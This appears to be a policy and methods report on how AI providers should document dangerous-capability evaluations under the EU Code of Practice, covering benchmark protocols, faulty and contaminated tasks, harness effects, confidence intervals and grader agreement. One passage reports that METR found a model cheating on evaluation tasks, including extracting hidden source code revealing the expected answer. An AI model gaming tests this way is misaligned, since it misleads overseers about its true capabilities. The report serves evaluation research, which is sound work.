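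For its most capable models on the market, a provider must also send an updated report at least every six months. The provider is exempt if the model has not changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk the provider identified. Even if the model has not changed, the provider must still update the report if outsiders find better ways to elicit the model's capabilities and this undermines the report's justification.

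Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog of what changed and why. For the hacking test, a useful entry would be "score on the longest tasks rose from 6 to 11 because of a new harness". An entry such as "updated cyber results" would leave out how close the model had come to the limit.

### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

Appendix 2 of the Code reduces the duties for a model that appears no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". A provider that sells a large model might use this provision for a smaller, cheaper version. Providers make the comparison separately for each risk, so a model could qualify for reduced duties on cyber attacks but not on biological weapons.

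A reference model must meet three conditions. First, it must either have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter appeared in July 2025, or have been through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a Model Report. Second, the provider must know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this if the provider developed the model. Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think that the model's risks are unacceptable.

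The new model must then pass three tests against the reference model:

- the provider foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm;
- the new model scores no higher, within a negligible margin of error, on light benchmarks of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk (the provider may disregard small increases that do not materially raise the risk);
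- the provider knows of no difference in abilities, propensities or safeguards that could materially increase the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk is higher.

A model that passes does not need independent external evaluators for the risk in question, before or after release. It can also be exempt from the six-monthly updates, and the provider need not publish a summary of its Model Report. The provider must still send the AI Office the full report and justify in it why both models qualify. Measure 3.2, which requires in-house evaluations, makes no exception for such models.

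*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the clause as "pretty broad ranging" and as one of several that keep the Code focused on the most advanced models. The clause offers little help to a company releasing a new leading model, because that model will normally score higher than its predecessors.

One objection is that light benchmarks are weak grounds for dispensing with outside testers. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bench-2-CoP* that established benchmarks were not designed to measure the systemic risks that the EU rules address. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, similarly describes safety benchmarks as still in development and argues that evaluating systemic risk takes more than traditional capability tests. Neither criticism is specifically about Appendix 2, but both apply directly to it. A smaller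 model could score below the reference model on short hacking tasks and still be better at long attacks.

The Code requires providers to include a safety margin when they compare two models, to allow for measurement errors and for gaps in what they know about the reference model. A provider might, for example, accept the smaller model only if it scores at least ten points lower on every benchmark. A margin works well for noisy scores but poorly when a benchmark leaves out the dangerous ability, because no margin on short tasks can show how a model handles long ones. The third test should cover such cases, but it depends largely on differences that the provider knows about, and a provider that skips outside evaluation is less likely to find them.

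The rule for older reference models adds to the problem. OpenAI's o3 was on the EU market before the Code appeared, so it could serve as a reference model without ever having a full assessment under the Code, if it meets the other two conditions. However, people have used it widely for more than a year, so serious problems have had time to surface.

If a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or to complete the work it skipped on the newer model. The Code does not require withdrawing the newer model in the meantime, unless the provider has reason to consider the risks unacceptable. The exemption is therefore easiest to defend for a smaller version of a model that outsiders have recently tested in depth, and hardest where light benchmarks are almost the only evidence about either model.

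## When can a developer rely on public benchmarks and protocols?

A developer that uses a published test can cite it instead of describing every task, and readers can compare the score with those of other models. The better reading of "or otherwise" in Annex XI is that EU providers may also use private methods. A public test is good evidence if the model still fails a fair share of the tasks, the tasks work properly, the answers have not leaked into training data and the developer records the settings that the test leaves open. For the most capable models, even widely used tests often do not meet all of these conditions.

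### What a public protocol fixes

According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an evaluation protocol covers the choice of tasks, the prompt format, and how the evaluator queries the model and scores the outputs. A public benchmark usually specifies only some of these.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. The model gets a description of a problem and the code from before programmers fixed it, and must change the code to solve the problem. A program then runs tests that the model has not seen, and the model gets credit only if its code passes all of them. The benchmark fixes the tasks and the grading, but evaluators choose most of the other settings. The research organisation Epoch AI ran the benchmark on many models and describes the choices it made in *SWE-bench Verified*.

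| Part of the protocol | What the benchmark supplies | What Epoch AI chose |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 problems | 484 problems, because 16 did not run reliably on its infrastructure |
| Grading | Hidden tests, all of which the code must pass | The same, with an amended list of tests for one problem |
| Prompt | A description of the problem | The description, the model's budget and tools, and an instruction not to change the tests |
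| Tools | Evaluator's choice | A command line and two tools for editing files |
| Limits | Evaluator's choice | 2 million tokens (word fragments) of new input and output, plus 20 million of text already processed |
| Internet access | Evaluator's choice | None. Epoch AI also deleted the later project history, which contains the human solutions |

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the problems and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Leaving out a few problems has little effect, and Epoch AI calculates that its own 16 exclusions could change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points. The harness can have a much larger effect. When Epoch AI upgraded its harness, environments and token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly. It gave the new set-up a new version number and retested the main models. Without that number, a reader could wrongly attribute the higher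 scores to better models.

Developers do not always report even the metric they used for a benchmark. When Dhar and colleagues compiled the published results for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, they could not list a metric for 6 of its 11 capability benchmarks.

The International Network advises evaluators to grade every model the same way, but it is less strict about prompts and settings. Evaluators should use the same prompt for every model if they want to know how models respond to that prompt. They may need a different prompt for each model if they want to know the most it can do, because a prompt that suits one model can make another look incapable.

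### Software, guidance and standards

Inspect is open evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body. It sends tasks to a model, handles errors, records what happens and includes many public benchmarks. Moonshot, from Singapore, does a similar job. Shared software reduces programming mistakes and makes it easier for others to repeat a test. But two evaluators can run the same benchmark in Inspect with different prompts, tools and limits, so stating that Inspect was used doesn't specify the protocol. The International Network recommends keeping the full logs and recording the exact version of the evaluation code, the model version, the host and all the settings.

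In the United States, NIST's draft guide to benchmark testing, AI 800-2, is voluntary. It covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed in March 2026, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version since. The International Network's July 2026 guide still cites the draft.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) criticizes the draft for treating the number of attempts per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers had tested 14 models, with five runs per task, and found that the same model often solved a task in one run and failed it in another under identical conditions. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could also make a model fail. They want several runs and varied wording to be basic requirements of a protocol.

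A second NIST draft, AI 200-2, describes a four-stage method for organisations to build evaluations around their own objectives, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). NIST (2026) accepted comments on the draft until 6 October.

Work on formal standards is at an earlier stage. In 2025, NIST published an outline for a "zero draft" on AI testing in general. NIST intends the draft to give standards bodies a starting point and to fit with current and future testing standards from the international organisations ISO and IEC. Europe does not yet appear to have a harmonised standard for testing general-purpose models. Such a standard would give providers a presumption of conformity, which the Code does not.

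The guidance from NIST and the International Network helps a provider write a protocol, but a provider that follows all of it still has to decide which hacking test to run and what score would be too high.

### What a public test adds

Public tests let readers compare a model with earlier ones. A score of 62% on 200 private hacking tasks means little to an outsider who doesn't know how other models scored on them. If the tasks were public, the outsider could look up how older models did and whether any of them caused problems after release.

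Other people can also run the test and compare settings if their score differs from the provider's. Because the tasks are public, the provider cannot quietly replace 20 tasks that produced an unfavourable result. It can still choose the public benchmark on which its model scores best, so it should state in its evaluation strategy which benchmarks it considered and why it rejected some of them.

Outsiders can find mistakes in a public test, while a private test may have just as many that only its owner can notice.

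### Faulty tasks

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had created in 2024 by selecting problems from an older benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. At least six experienced software engineers had reviewed each of 138 problems and found serious faults in at least 82 of them (59.4%).

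In 49 of these, the hidden tests required a specific implementation detail. One test looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution with a different name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for features the description had not asked for. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI chose because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. Problems whose tests reject correct answers are bound to be common in such a group. If the other 362 problems had no faults, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16.4% of the benchmark, still well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI had previously estimated.

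Even a 16.4% share of faulty problems is enough to distort comparisons between the best models. A model that solved everything except the 82 faulty problems would score 83.6%, and the highest score at the time of the audit was 80.9%. Most of the apparent room for improvement may therefore have consisted of faulty problems.

An audit of problems that a model fails is unlikely to find tests that are too lenient. METR (2026) looked at lenient tests by asking four maintainers, who decide which changes a software project accepts, to review solutions that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic grader. The review covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems, and METR reports that the maintainers would have rejected many of the solutions. This shows that a solution that passes may not be ready to use. It does not prove that the rejected solutions failed to fix the problems, because maintainers can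 also reject working code for other reasons, such as poor style.

Changing to a newer benchmark may not help. OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro but later estimated, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

When tests measure a dangerous capability, rejecting correct solutions is the more worrying error because it makes the model look less capable than it is. If a provider relies on a low score to justify a release, it should have someone inspect a sample of the failed tasks and record how many failed because of a faulty test.

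### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple puzzle games without instructions. The model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model, published on the same day in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

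The games were the same, but the model's memory worked differently. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that earlier discoveries are not lost. The two best scores came from different levels of reasoning effort, but the gap was also large when the effort level was the same. At maximum effort, the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. At low effort, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%, respectively.

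OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the benchmark's public games with the official harness. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, the score rose to 38.3%. OpenAI argues that evaluators should use these settings because its own products use them.

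OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but its argument is sound if the aim is to predict how the model will behave for customers. ARC Prize, however, uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface. It now plans to report both scores, clearly labeled.

When different harnesses produce different scores, a provider should give more weight to the higher score in a safety decision, because an attacker can choose the harness that works best and the Code requires providers to bring out what a model can do. A provider that tested its model's hacking ability only with a generic harness could place the model in too low a risk tier. It should still run the generic harness to compare its model with a competitor's.

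Readers who don't know which harness produced a score can easily make the wrong comparison. The news site TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, the Standard one. With the same harness, the scores were 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

### Saturated tests and leaked answers

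A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so highly that their results no longer distinguish them. This can happen within months. The ARC Prize Foundation introduced the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), dated 27 March. People could solve all of its environments in earlier tests, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had almost reached the maximum score with one harness, although the Standard harness still left room to distinguish models.

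A very high score shows that a model has the tested ability, but not how far the ability extends. This is a particular problem for the Code's "similarly safe or safer" comparison, in which a new model must score no higher than a reference model on lightweight benchmarks. If both score 99%, the new model could be much more capable and the results would not show it. A provider should then use a harder test or accept that the comparison proves very little.

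**Contamination** means that a model's training data included a test's questions or answers, so its score partly reflects memory. SWE-bench Verified is especially vulnerable because both its problems and their solutions come from public software projects. OpenAI suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff had judged almost impossible. One task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not explicitly specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from a later version of the software.

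Those 31 tasks are 6.2% of the benchmark. If the model solved all of them only through memorization, that would have added about six points to its score, roughly as much as the best reported score had risen in the previous six months.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, to test what they had memorized. The models were GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For at least some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human solution or specific wording from the problem. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's identification number. GPT-5 had the solutions and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the clearest cases for leaks. OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks that each model had memorized, so the experiment shows contamination in models from three companies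 but not how much it raised their scores.

Contamination does not always make a test less safe to rely on. If a model has seen the answers to a hacking benchmark and still scores below the provider's limit, the low score is, if anything, more reassuring. But contamination makes a good result on a safeguard test less reassuring, because a model trained on a published list of forbidden requests may refuse every item and then comply when someone rewords one.

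Keeping the questions secret reduces the risk of contamination. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on data it withholds from developers, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. The programme starts with models that handle images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Scale AI and a NIST centre have developed DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, a Scale executive says that governments need tests that models have never seen.

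Secret tests run by an outside body still allow comparison, since every model gets the same questions. Scale, for example, has tested about 30 models on DualChem. But the public can't check secret questions for the kinds of fault that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, so an independent reviewer should.

### Documenting an altered or private test

McCaslin and colleagues give OpenAI's open-ended version of ProtocolQA as an example of an altered benchmark. It shows why a note such as "modified for difficulty" is not enough. Guessing yields about a quarter of the answers on a multiple-choice test with four options, but almost none when the model has to write the answer itself. Grading written answers also requires judgement. Scores from the original test, including any human scores, are therefore no longer a fair comparison.

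A developer that alters a public test should document:

- the version it started from, every change it made and the reason for each one;
- which tasks it removed, and whether it did so before or after seeing the model's results;
- how the new grading works and how it checked the grades, if the format changed;
- the score on the original version, or on a sample of it, so that readers can see the effect of the changes;
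- which published scores and human baselines no longer apply.

The timing of task removals matters because a broken task and an inconvenient one can look much the same in hindsight. Epoch AI's record is a good model because it includes technical reasons for its 16 exclusions and the most they could change a score.

Developers also need to record changes to prompts and tools, even if the tasks stay the same. The International Network advises evaluators to note what they changed at each step, why, and how the score changed. It also warns against tuning the set-up on the tasks that produce the final score, which it calls one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five tasks for first experiments, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the reported result.

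In the documented hacking test, two engineers spent three weeks improving the prompts and tools, but the entry does not list the tasks they practised on. If they used the same 200 tasks as the test, the 62% may partly reflect a set-up that suits those tasks unusually well. The suggested split would leave only about 40 to 60 tasks for the final score, including perhaps ten of the long ones that decide the risk tier. The provider might do better to practise on a separate public benchmark and save all 200 private tasks for the final test.

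A private test has no published description, so the developer has to supply one. Under the checklist by McCaslin and colleagues, the developer should report the number and type of questions, an example question with the model's response, and how it wrote the grading rules and checked their quality. If people graded the answers, the developer should describe the graders and report how often they agreed. If another model graded the answers, the developer should name that model and state whether anyone compared its grades with human ones.

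A developer that uses a private benchmark should say why it did not use a public one, who has seen the questions, and whether the questions could have entered the model's training data. Running a well-known public benchmark as well would give readers a point of comparison. If the two results disagree sharply, the developer should investigate and report the reason, which could be contamination in the public benchmark or faulty tasks in the private one.

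## Which criteria and metrics should be reported, and how certain are the results?

After choosing a test, a provider must decide what to measure and which result would change its plans. Annex XI requires it to describe the metric, such as the share of hacking tasks solved, and the criterion, such as the 30% limit on the longest tasks. The provider should also report how uncertain the score is, since a model close to the limit may score above or below it by chance.

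### Choosing a metric

The score in the hacking example is 41%, 62% or 83%, depending on whether the model must solve a task in all five attempts, in a single attempt or in at least one of five. McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to be the most informative figures for dangerous capabilities. The mean describes typical behaviour, while the maximum matters because one dangerous answer can be enough to do harm. A developer that reports a maximum must also report the number of runs, because extra runs can raise the best score but never lower it.

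The name of a metric is often too vague. "Accuracy" on written answers could mean the share that match the answer key exactly or the share that a grader accepts as equivalent. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least some answers. Exact matching takes little effort, but it can mark a correct answer wrong because it uses different units from the answer key.

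### Risk tiers

Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, signatories must base their measurable risk tiers on what the model can do, but they may add other factors, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the harm. They must include at least one tier that the model has not reached. Otherwise, a provider whose model had passed the top tier would have no further warning threshold.

Tiers are compulsory for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For other risks, a signatory may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It must justify how its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable, outline the safeguards each tier would require, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached.

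A provider still has to link a tier to a particular test. In the hacking example, the tier covers every eight-hour challenge in the world, but the provider has only 40 of them. It therefore needs a second rule for its own test, which is the 30% limit.

Some tests can support a conclusion in only one direction. McCaslin and colleagues distinguish scores that "rule in" a capability from scores that "rule out" one. In their example, science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scores lower almost certainly lacks expert skill, because the test is easier than real laboratory work. A model that scores higher might have that skill, but the developer would need a harder test to find out.

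### Setting the criterion before the test

Suppose the provider of the hacking model had set a limit of 50% without choosing a metric. After the test, it could report the 41% and pass, and a reader who saw only that figure would have no reason to object. Setting the criterion and its metric in advance prevents the provider from choosing the metric after seeing the results.

McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state whether they chose their thresholds before or after the test, and whether they registered beforehand how they would interpret the results, publicly or with a credible third party. In their example, a developer tells the British and American government testing bodies in advance that it will raise the model's risk tier if at least three of five listed conditions are met.

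The usual objection to setting criteria before testing is that developers may then discover broken tasks, or an unexpected shortcut that makes the planned threshold meaningless. McCaslin and colleagues let developers change their interpretation as long as they acknowledge the change, which seems the right compromise. Readers need the reasons for a threshold as well as its date, because a limit of 95% would offer little protection even if the provider had registered it a year before the test.

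The Code only partly ensures that criteria are set before testing. Signatories must confirm their Framework, which contains the tiers, within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before release. Those deadlines do not cover the score on a particular test that would count as reaching a tier. A provider that wants to show it set that score early should keep a dated record of it or send it to the AI Office before testing.

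### The Code's three marks of rigour

Appendix 3.1 requires the full pre-release evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The glossary in Zacherl's copy of the Code suggests evidence for each. The last column of the table applies these suggestions to the documentation of the hacking test.

| Mark of rigour | Meaning | Suggested evidence | Gap in the hacking entry |
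|---|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is accurate for the conditions of the test | Large enough samples, measures of statistical significance and power, disclosed settings, test data kept out of training, repeat runs under varied conditions, close reading of transcripts, blind grading or figures for grader agreement | No margin of error |
| External validity | The result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test | A description of the test environment, its differences from the real world and its variety | No account of how varied the target systems were |
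| Reproducibility | Others obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions | Peer review or independent repetition, secure release of data and code to the AI Office, public tools and standards | Unpublished tasks, with no offer of access |

The suggestions are examples, so a signatory can demonstrate rigour in other ways. Some of the aims conflict. Cutting off internet access improves internal validity by stopping a model from looking up solutions, but it makes the test less realistic because real attackers have internet access. A reproducible result can be wrong, since everyone who runs the same faulty grader will get the same faulty score.

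### How precise is a score of 62%?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a test as a random sample from a much larger imaginary set. The aim is to estimate the score that the model would get on the whole set. If each task is either solved or not, the standard error, which measures the typical sampling error, is:

√(score × (1 − score) ÷ number of tasks)

A score of 62% on 200 independent tasks has a standard error of √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 200), or 3.4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 55.3% to 68.7%. If the provider had set a limit of 65% for the whole test, the score would be below it, but the result would not rule out a true score above the limit.

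The interval would be narrower if the provider only wanted to know how the model does on these 200 tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, proposes a formal statistical model for such questions. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, it separates "benchmark accuracy", performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance across a broader population of similar questions.

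The difference is easy to calculate for the invented model, because only the 88 tasks it has a 50% chance of solving can change its score between runs. In about 95% of runs on the same tasks, the model would score between 57% and 67%. Two properly conducted runs could differ by more than six points, so an official should consider chance variation before treating a failed reproduction as a sign of misconduct. The wider interval is the relevant one for a safety decision, because attackers will not limit themselves to the provider's 200 tasks.

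Repeated attempts reduce the margin, but only to a limit. If the model tries each task five times and the provider averages the results, the margin falls from 6.7 points to 5.3. Even with unlimited attempts, it would be 4.9, since the provider would still have only 200 tasks. If the provider treated the five attempts at each task as separate tasks, it would have 1,000 results and a margin of 3.0 points, which would be too small because attempts at the same task are related.

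Miller also warns against lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of its answers, just to get steadier scores. Lowering it changes the model's behaviour and can change its average score. In one of his theoretical examples, the expected score on a set of true/false questions rises from 67% to 75% when the temperature falls to zero.

### Tasks that come in groups

The calculation for 200 tasks assumes that they are independent. Suppose the provider built 40 computer systems and wrote five tasks for each. A model that does well on one of a system's tasks will probably do well on the other four, so the test provides less information than 200 unrelated tasks would.

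Statisticians allow for this with a design effect, which for equal groups is 1 + (group size − 1) × the correlation within groups. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The test is then about as informative as 67 independent tasks. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of 3, to 5.9 points, and the interval widens to about 50% to 74%.

Miller found effects of this size in real tests of Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, allowing for the groups raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only about 10%. He concluded that the intervals in Meta's report on its Llama 3 models were probably too narrow for reading tests. Providers should therefore report the number of groups as well as the number of tasks. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library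 for these calculations, so they need not take much extra work.

### The 40 tasks that decide the tier

The model solved 6 of the 40 longest hacking tasks, or 15%, against the provider's limit of 30%. The simple formula gives an interval from 4% to 26%, but that formula is unreliable for low scores on small tests. An exact calculation gives about 6% to 30%, and the upper end is only just below the limit. With five attempts per task, the model solved 10 of the 40, and the exact interval is 13% to 41%.

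If the 40 tasks also came in groups of five with the same correlation, even the interval for one attempt would extend to roughly 34%. The tier, at 50%, is outside all these intervals. The provider can still defend its conclusion that the model has not reached the tier, but its claim that the model is below the provider's own limit is much weaker.

The provider could have avoided the ambiguity by stating in advance whether the 30% limit applied to the score or to the upper end of the interval. Applying it to the upper end is stricter and gives the provider a reason to write more tasks, because the limit is harder to meet with a small test.

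### Rare successes and zero results

An attacker who can keep trying may not need a high success rate. If a model has a 10% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The chance would be lower if a model that fails once tends to fail again in the same way, so testers should measure repeated attempts rather than rely on this formula.

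A result of zero successes is also uncertain. If a model fails a dangerous task in all 30 trials, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its true success rate is close to 10%, because a model with a 9.5% success rate would still have a 5% chance of failing every trial. At that rate, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, even though the model never succeeded in testing. The provider would need about 300 trials without a success to bring the upper bound down to 1%.

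### Comparing two models

The previous hacking model solved 88 of the 200 tasks (44%), so the new one scored 18 points higher. If the provider treats the two scores as separate samples, the interval for the difference is about 8 to 28 points. Miller recommends comparing the models task by task instead, because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the interval narrows to about 11 to 25 points without extra testing.

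Small differences are much harder to detect, which matters when a provider relies on the Code's "similarly safe or safer" provision. With 200 tasks and the same correlation, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about ten points. Detecting a three-point difference as reliably would take about 2,000 tasks. A provider that finds "no significant difference" on a small test may have used too few tasks to detect one. This is why the Code's glossary mentions statistical power, the chance that a test detects a real effect.

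### How a scoring rule can change the finding

Confidence intervals do not account for disagreement about what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it can complete half the time. With METR's usual harness, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

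| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

If a risk tier began at 24 hours, the model would be below it by METR's standard method and above it by the other two. None of the three methods is clearly correct. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding those attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

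Time horizons are particularly sensitive to such choices because they rest on few long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. The effect on a simple percentage would be smaller. If 20 of the 124 solved hacking tasks involved cheating, the score would be 52% if those tasks counted as failures, 58% if they were left out and 62% if they counted as successes. A provider should report all three scores if the choice could affect its decision.

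METR does not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, it nevertheless concluded that the model had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. When a conclusion rests on evidence other than the headline metric, the documentation should make this just as clear.

### Agreement between graders

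A program can check an answer that is a secret string, but written answers need human or model graders, who may disagree. The share of answers on which two graders agree can be misleading because some agreement happens by chance. Two graders who each pass 80% of answers at random would agree on 68% of them. If two graders with the same pass rate agree on 84%, their agreement is only halfway between chance and perfect. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, would be (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.5.

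McCaslin and colleagues ask for such a statistic, along with the number of graders for each answer, whether the graders knew which answers came from the model, and how they settled disagreements. If graders drop disputed answers, the developer should report how many, because those may be the hardest to judge.

When a model grades the answers, McCaslin and colleagues accept a correlation with expert grades as evidence of the grader's accuracy. In their example, experts check 192 of 1,920 responses and the correlation is about 0.8. But a correlation shows only whether the grader ranks answers as the experts do, so a grader that gave every answer ten points too many could still correlate perfectly with them. The developer should also report the average difference between the grader's scores and the experts', and whether the grader comes from the same family as the tested model, because graders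 have been found to favour models from their own family.

Grading errors do not shrink as a test gets longer. If a grader fails 10% of correct answers and passes 5% of wrong ones, a model that answers 67% correctly will score about 62%, however many questions the test has.

### Human baselines

A human baseline shows how a model's score compares with people's performance. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, and the time, tools and payment they received. A developer should also give an interval for the human score. In one of their examples, 15 experts average 62%, with an interval from about 52% to 72%, so a model that scored 66% would not clearly have beaten them.

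Tired or poorly paid participants may do badly, which makes the model look more dangerous by comparison. In the hacking test, an error could also make the model look less dangerous. The provider used three professional testers to decide which tasks take a median expert eight hours, and three people are too few to rule out that all of them were unusually fast. If they were, some tasks that they finished in six hours would take a median expert eight. The provider would have left these tasks out of the group that decides the tier, and the model might well have solved a larger share of them than of the other 40.

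When a human comparison is impossible or uninformative, McCaslin and colleagues want developers to explain why and provide another point of reference, such as thresholds set by a panel of experts. They also allow developers to compare their model with a more capable one, but warn of a ratchet effect. If each model only has to look acceptable compared with the last, the absolute level of danger can rise without any single comparison revealing it.

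### Does the test measure what it claims to measure?

A precise score is of little use if the tasks measure the wrong thing. "Construct validity" is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts assess the construct validity of the 445 benchmarks by examining the ability each was meant to measure, its tasks, its metric and the conclusions its creators drew.

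Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that their benchmark measured the intended ability. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Of the articles, 32.4% compared results with a human baseline, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. When two reviewers coded the same article, their agreement was only moderate (kappa 0.52), so some of these percentages depend on judgement. The review covered research papers published up to 2024, and developers' private safety tests may be better or worse.

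Test tasks can differ from the ability they are meant to measure in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition whose questions use convenient numbers because entrants have no calculators. A high score there would not predict how well a model handles awkward numbers. Similarly, a hacking test in which every system has exactly one planted flaw may measure whether a model can exploit a flaw it knows exists, while a real attacker must first find out whether there is one.

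Providers can partly check this with scores from other tests. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), tests of the same ability should give related results, and those results should be distinguishable from scores for other abilities. To apply this, the provider would run several models on its own hacking test, a public hacking test and an unrelated test, such as one on chemistry. If scores on its own test correlated as strongly with the chemistry scores as with the public hacking scores, the test might mostly reflect general ability. The provider should then hesitate to present 62% as a measure of hacking skill.

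## How should a developer find and describe limitations?

Sampling error is the easiest reason to distrust a score to calculate, but it is not the only one. A provider also has to look for limitations of the model (what it does badly or unreliably) and limitations of the evaluation (why a result may mislead). "Limitations" in Annex XI could mean either, so a useful file covers both. A company that wants to build a product on the model mostly needs to know where it fails. Where the tests might be wrong matters most to an official judging the provider's safety argument.

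### What the model does badly

Measure 3.2 of the Code requires **open-ended testing**, in which testers have no fixed list of tasks and follow up whatever looks odd. A fixed test can reveal only the kinds of failure its writers thought of. Testers still need somewhere to start, and under Zacherl's copy of the Code, signatories design their evaluations partly from information not tied to one model, such as incident databases, research papers and expert interviews. An appendix lists tendencies to look for, including invented facts, discriminatory bias and unreliable performance.

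Developers can also start from user complaints. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built from ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. OpenAI checks whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. It warns that the error rates will be much higher than in normal use, because it chose conversations in which models tend to go wrong.

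A report on open-ended testing should state who did the testing, how long they spent and what they tried. If the testers found nothing new, the provider should still report the testing and how extensive it was.

**Reading transcripts** shows why a model failed. Suppose staff read all 76 failed runs in the hacking test and find that the model gave up early in 30, misread a tool's output in 25 and ran out of time in 21. Giving up early is a weakness customers would want to know about, but running out of time may be a fault of the test. Appendix 3.4 of the Code requires providers to give testers enough engineering support to look for bugs and refusals that lower scores artificially. Nobody can read every transcript from a large testing programme, so a developer may use another model to pick out transcripts for people to read. The developer's report should then state how many transcripts there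 were, how many of them people read, how the developer chose those and how often the other model missed something.

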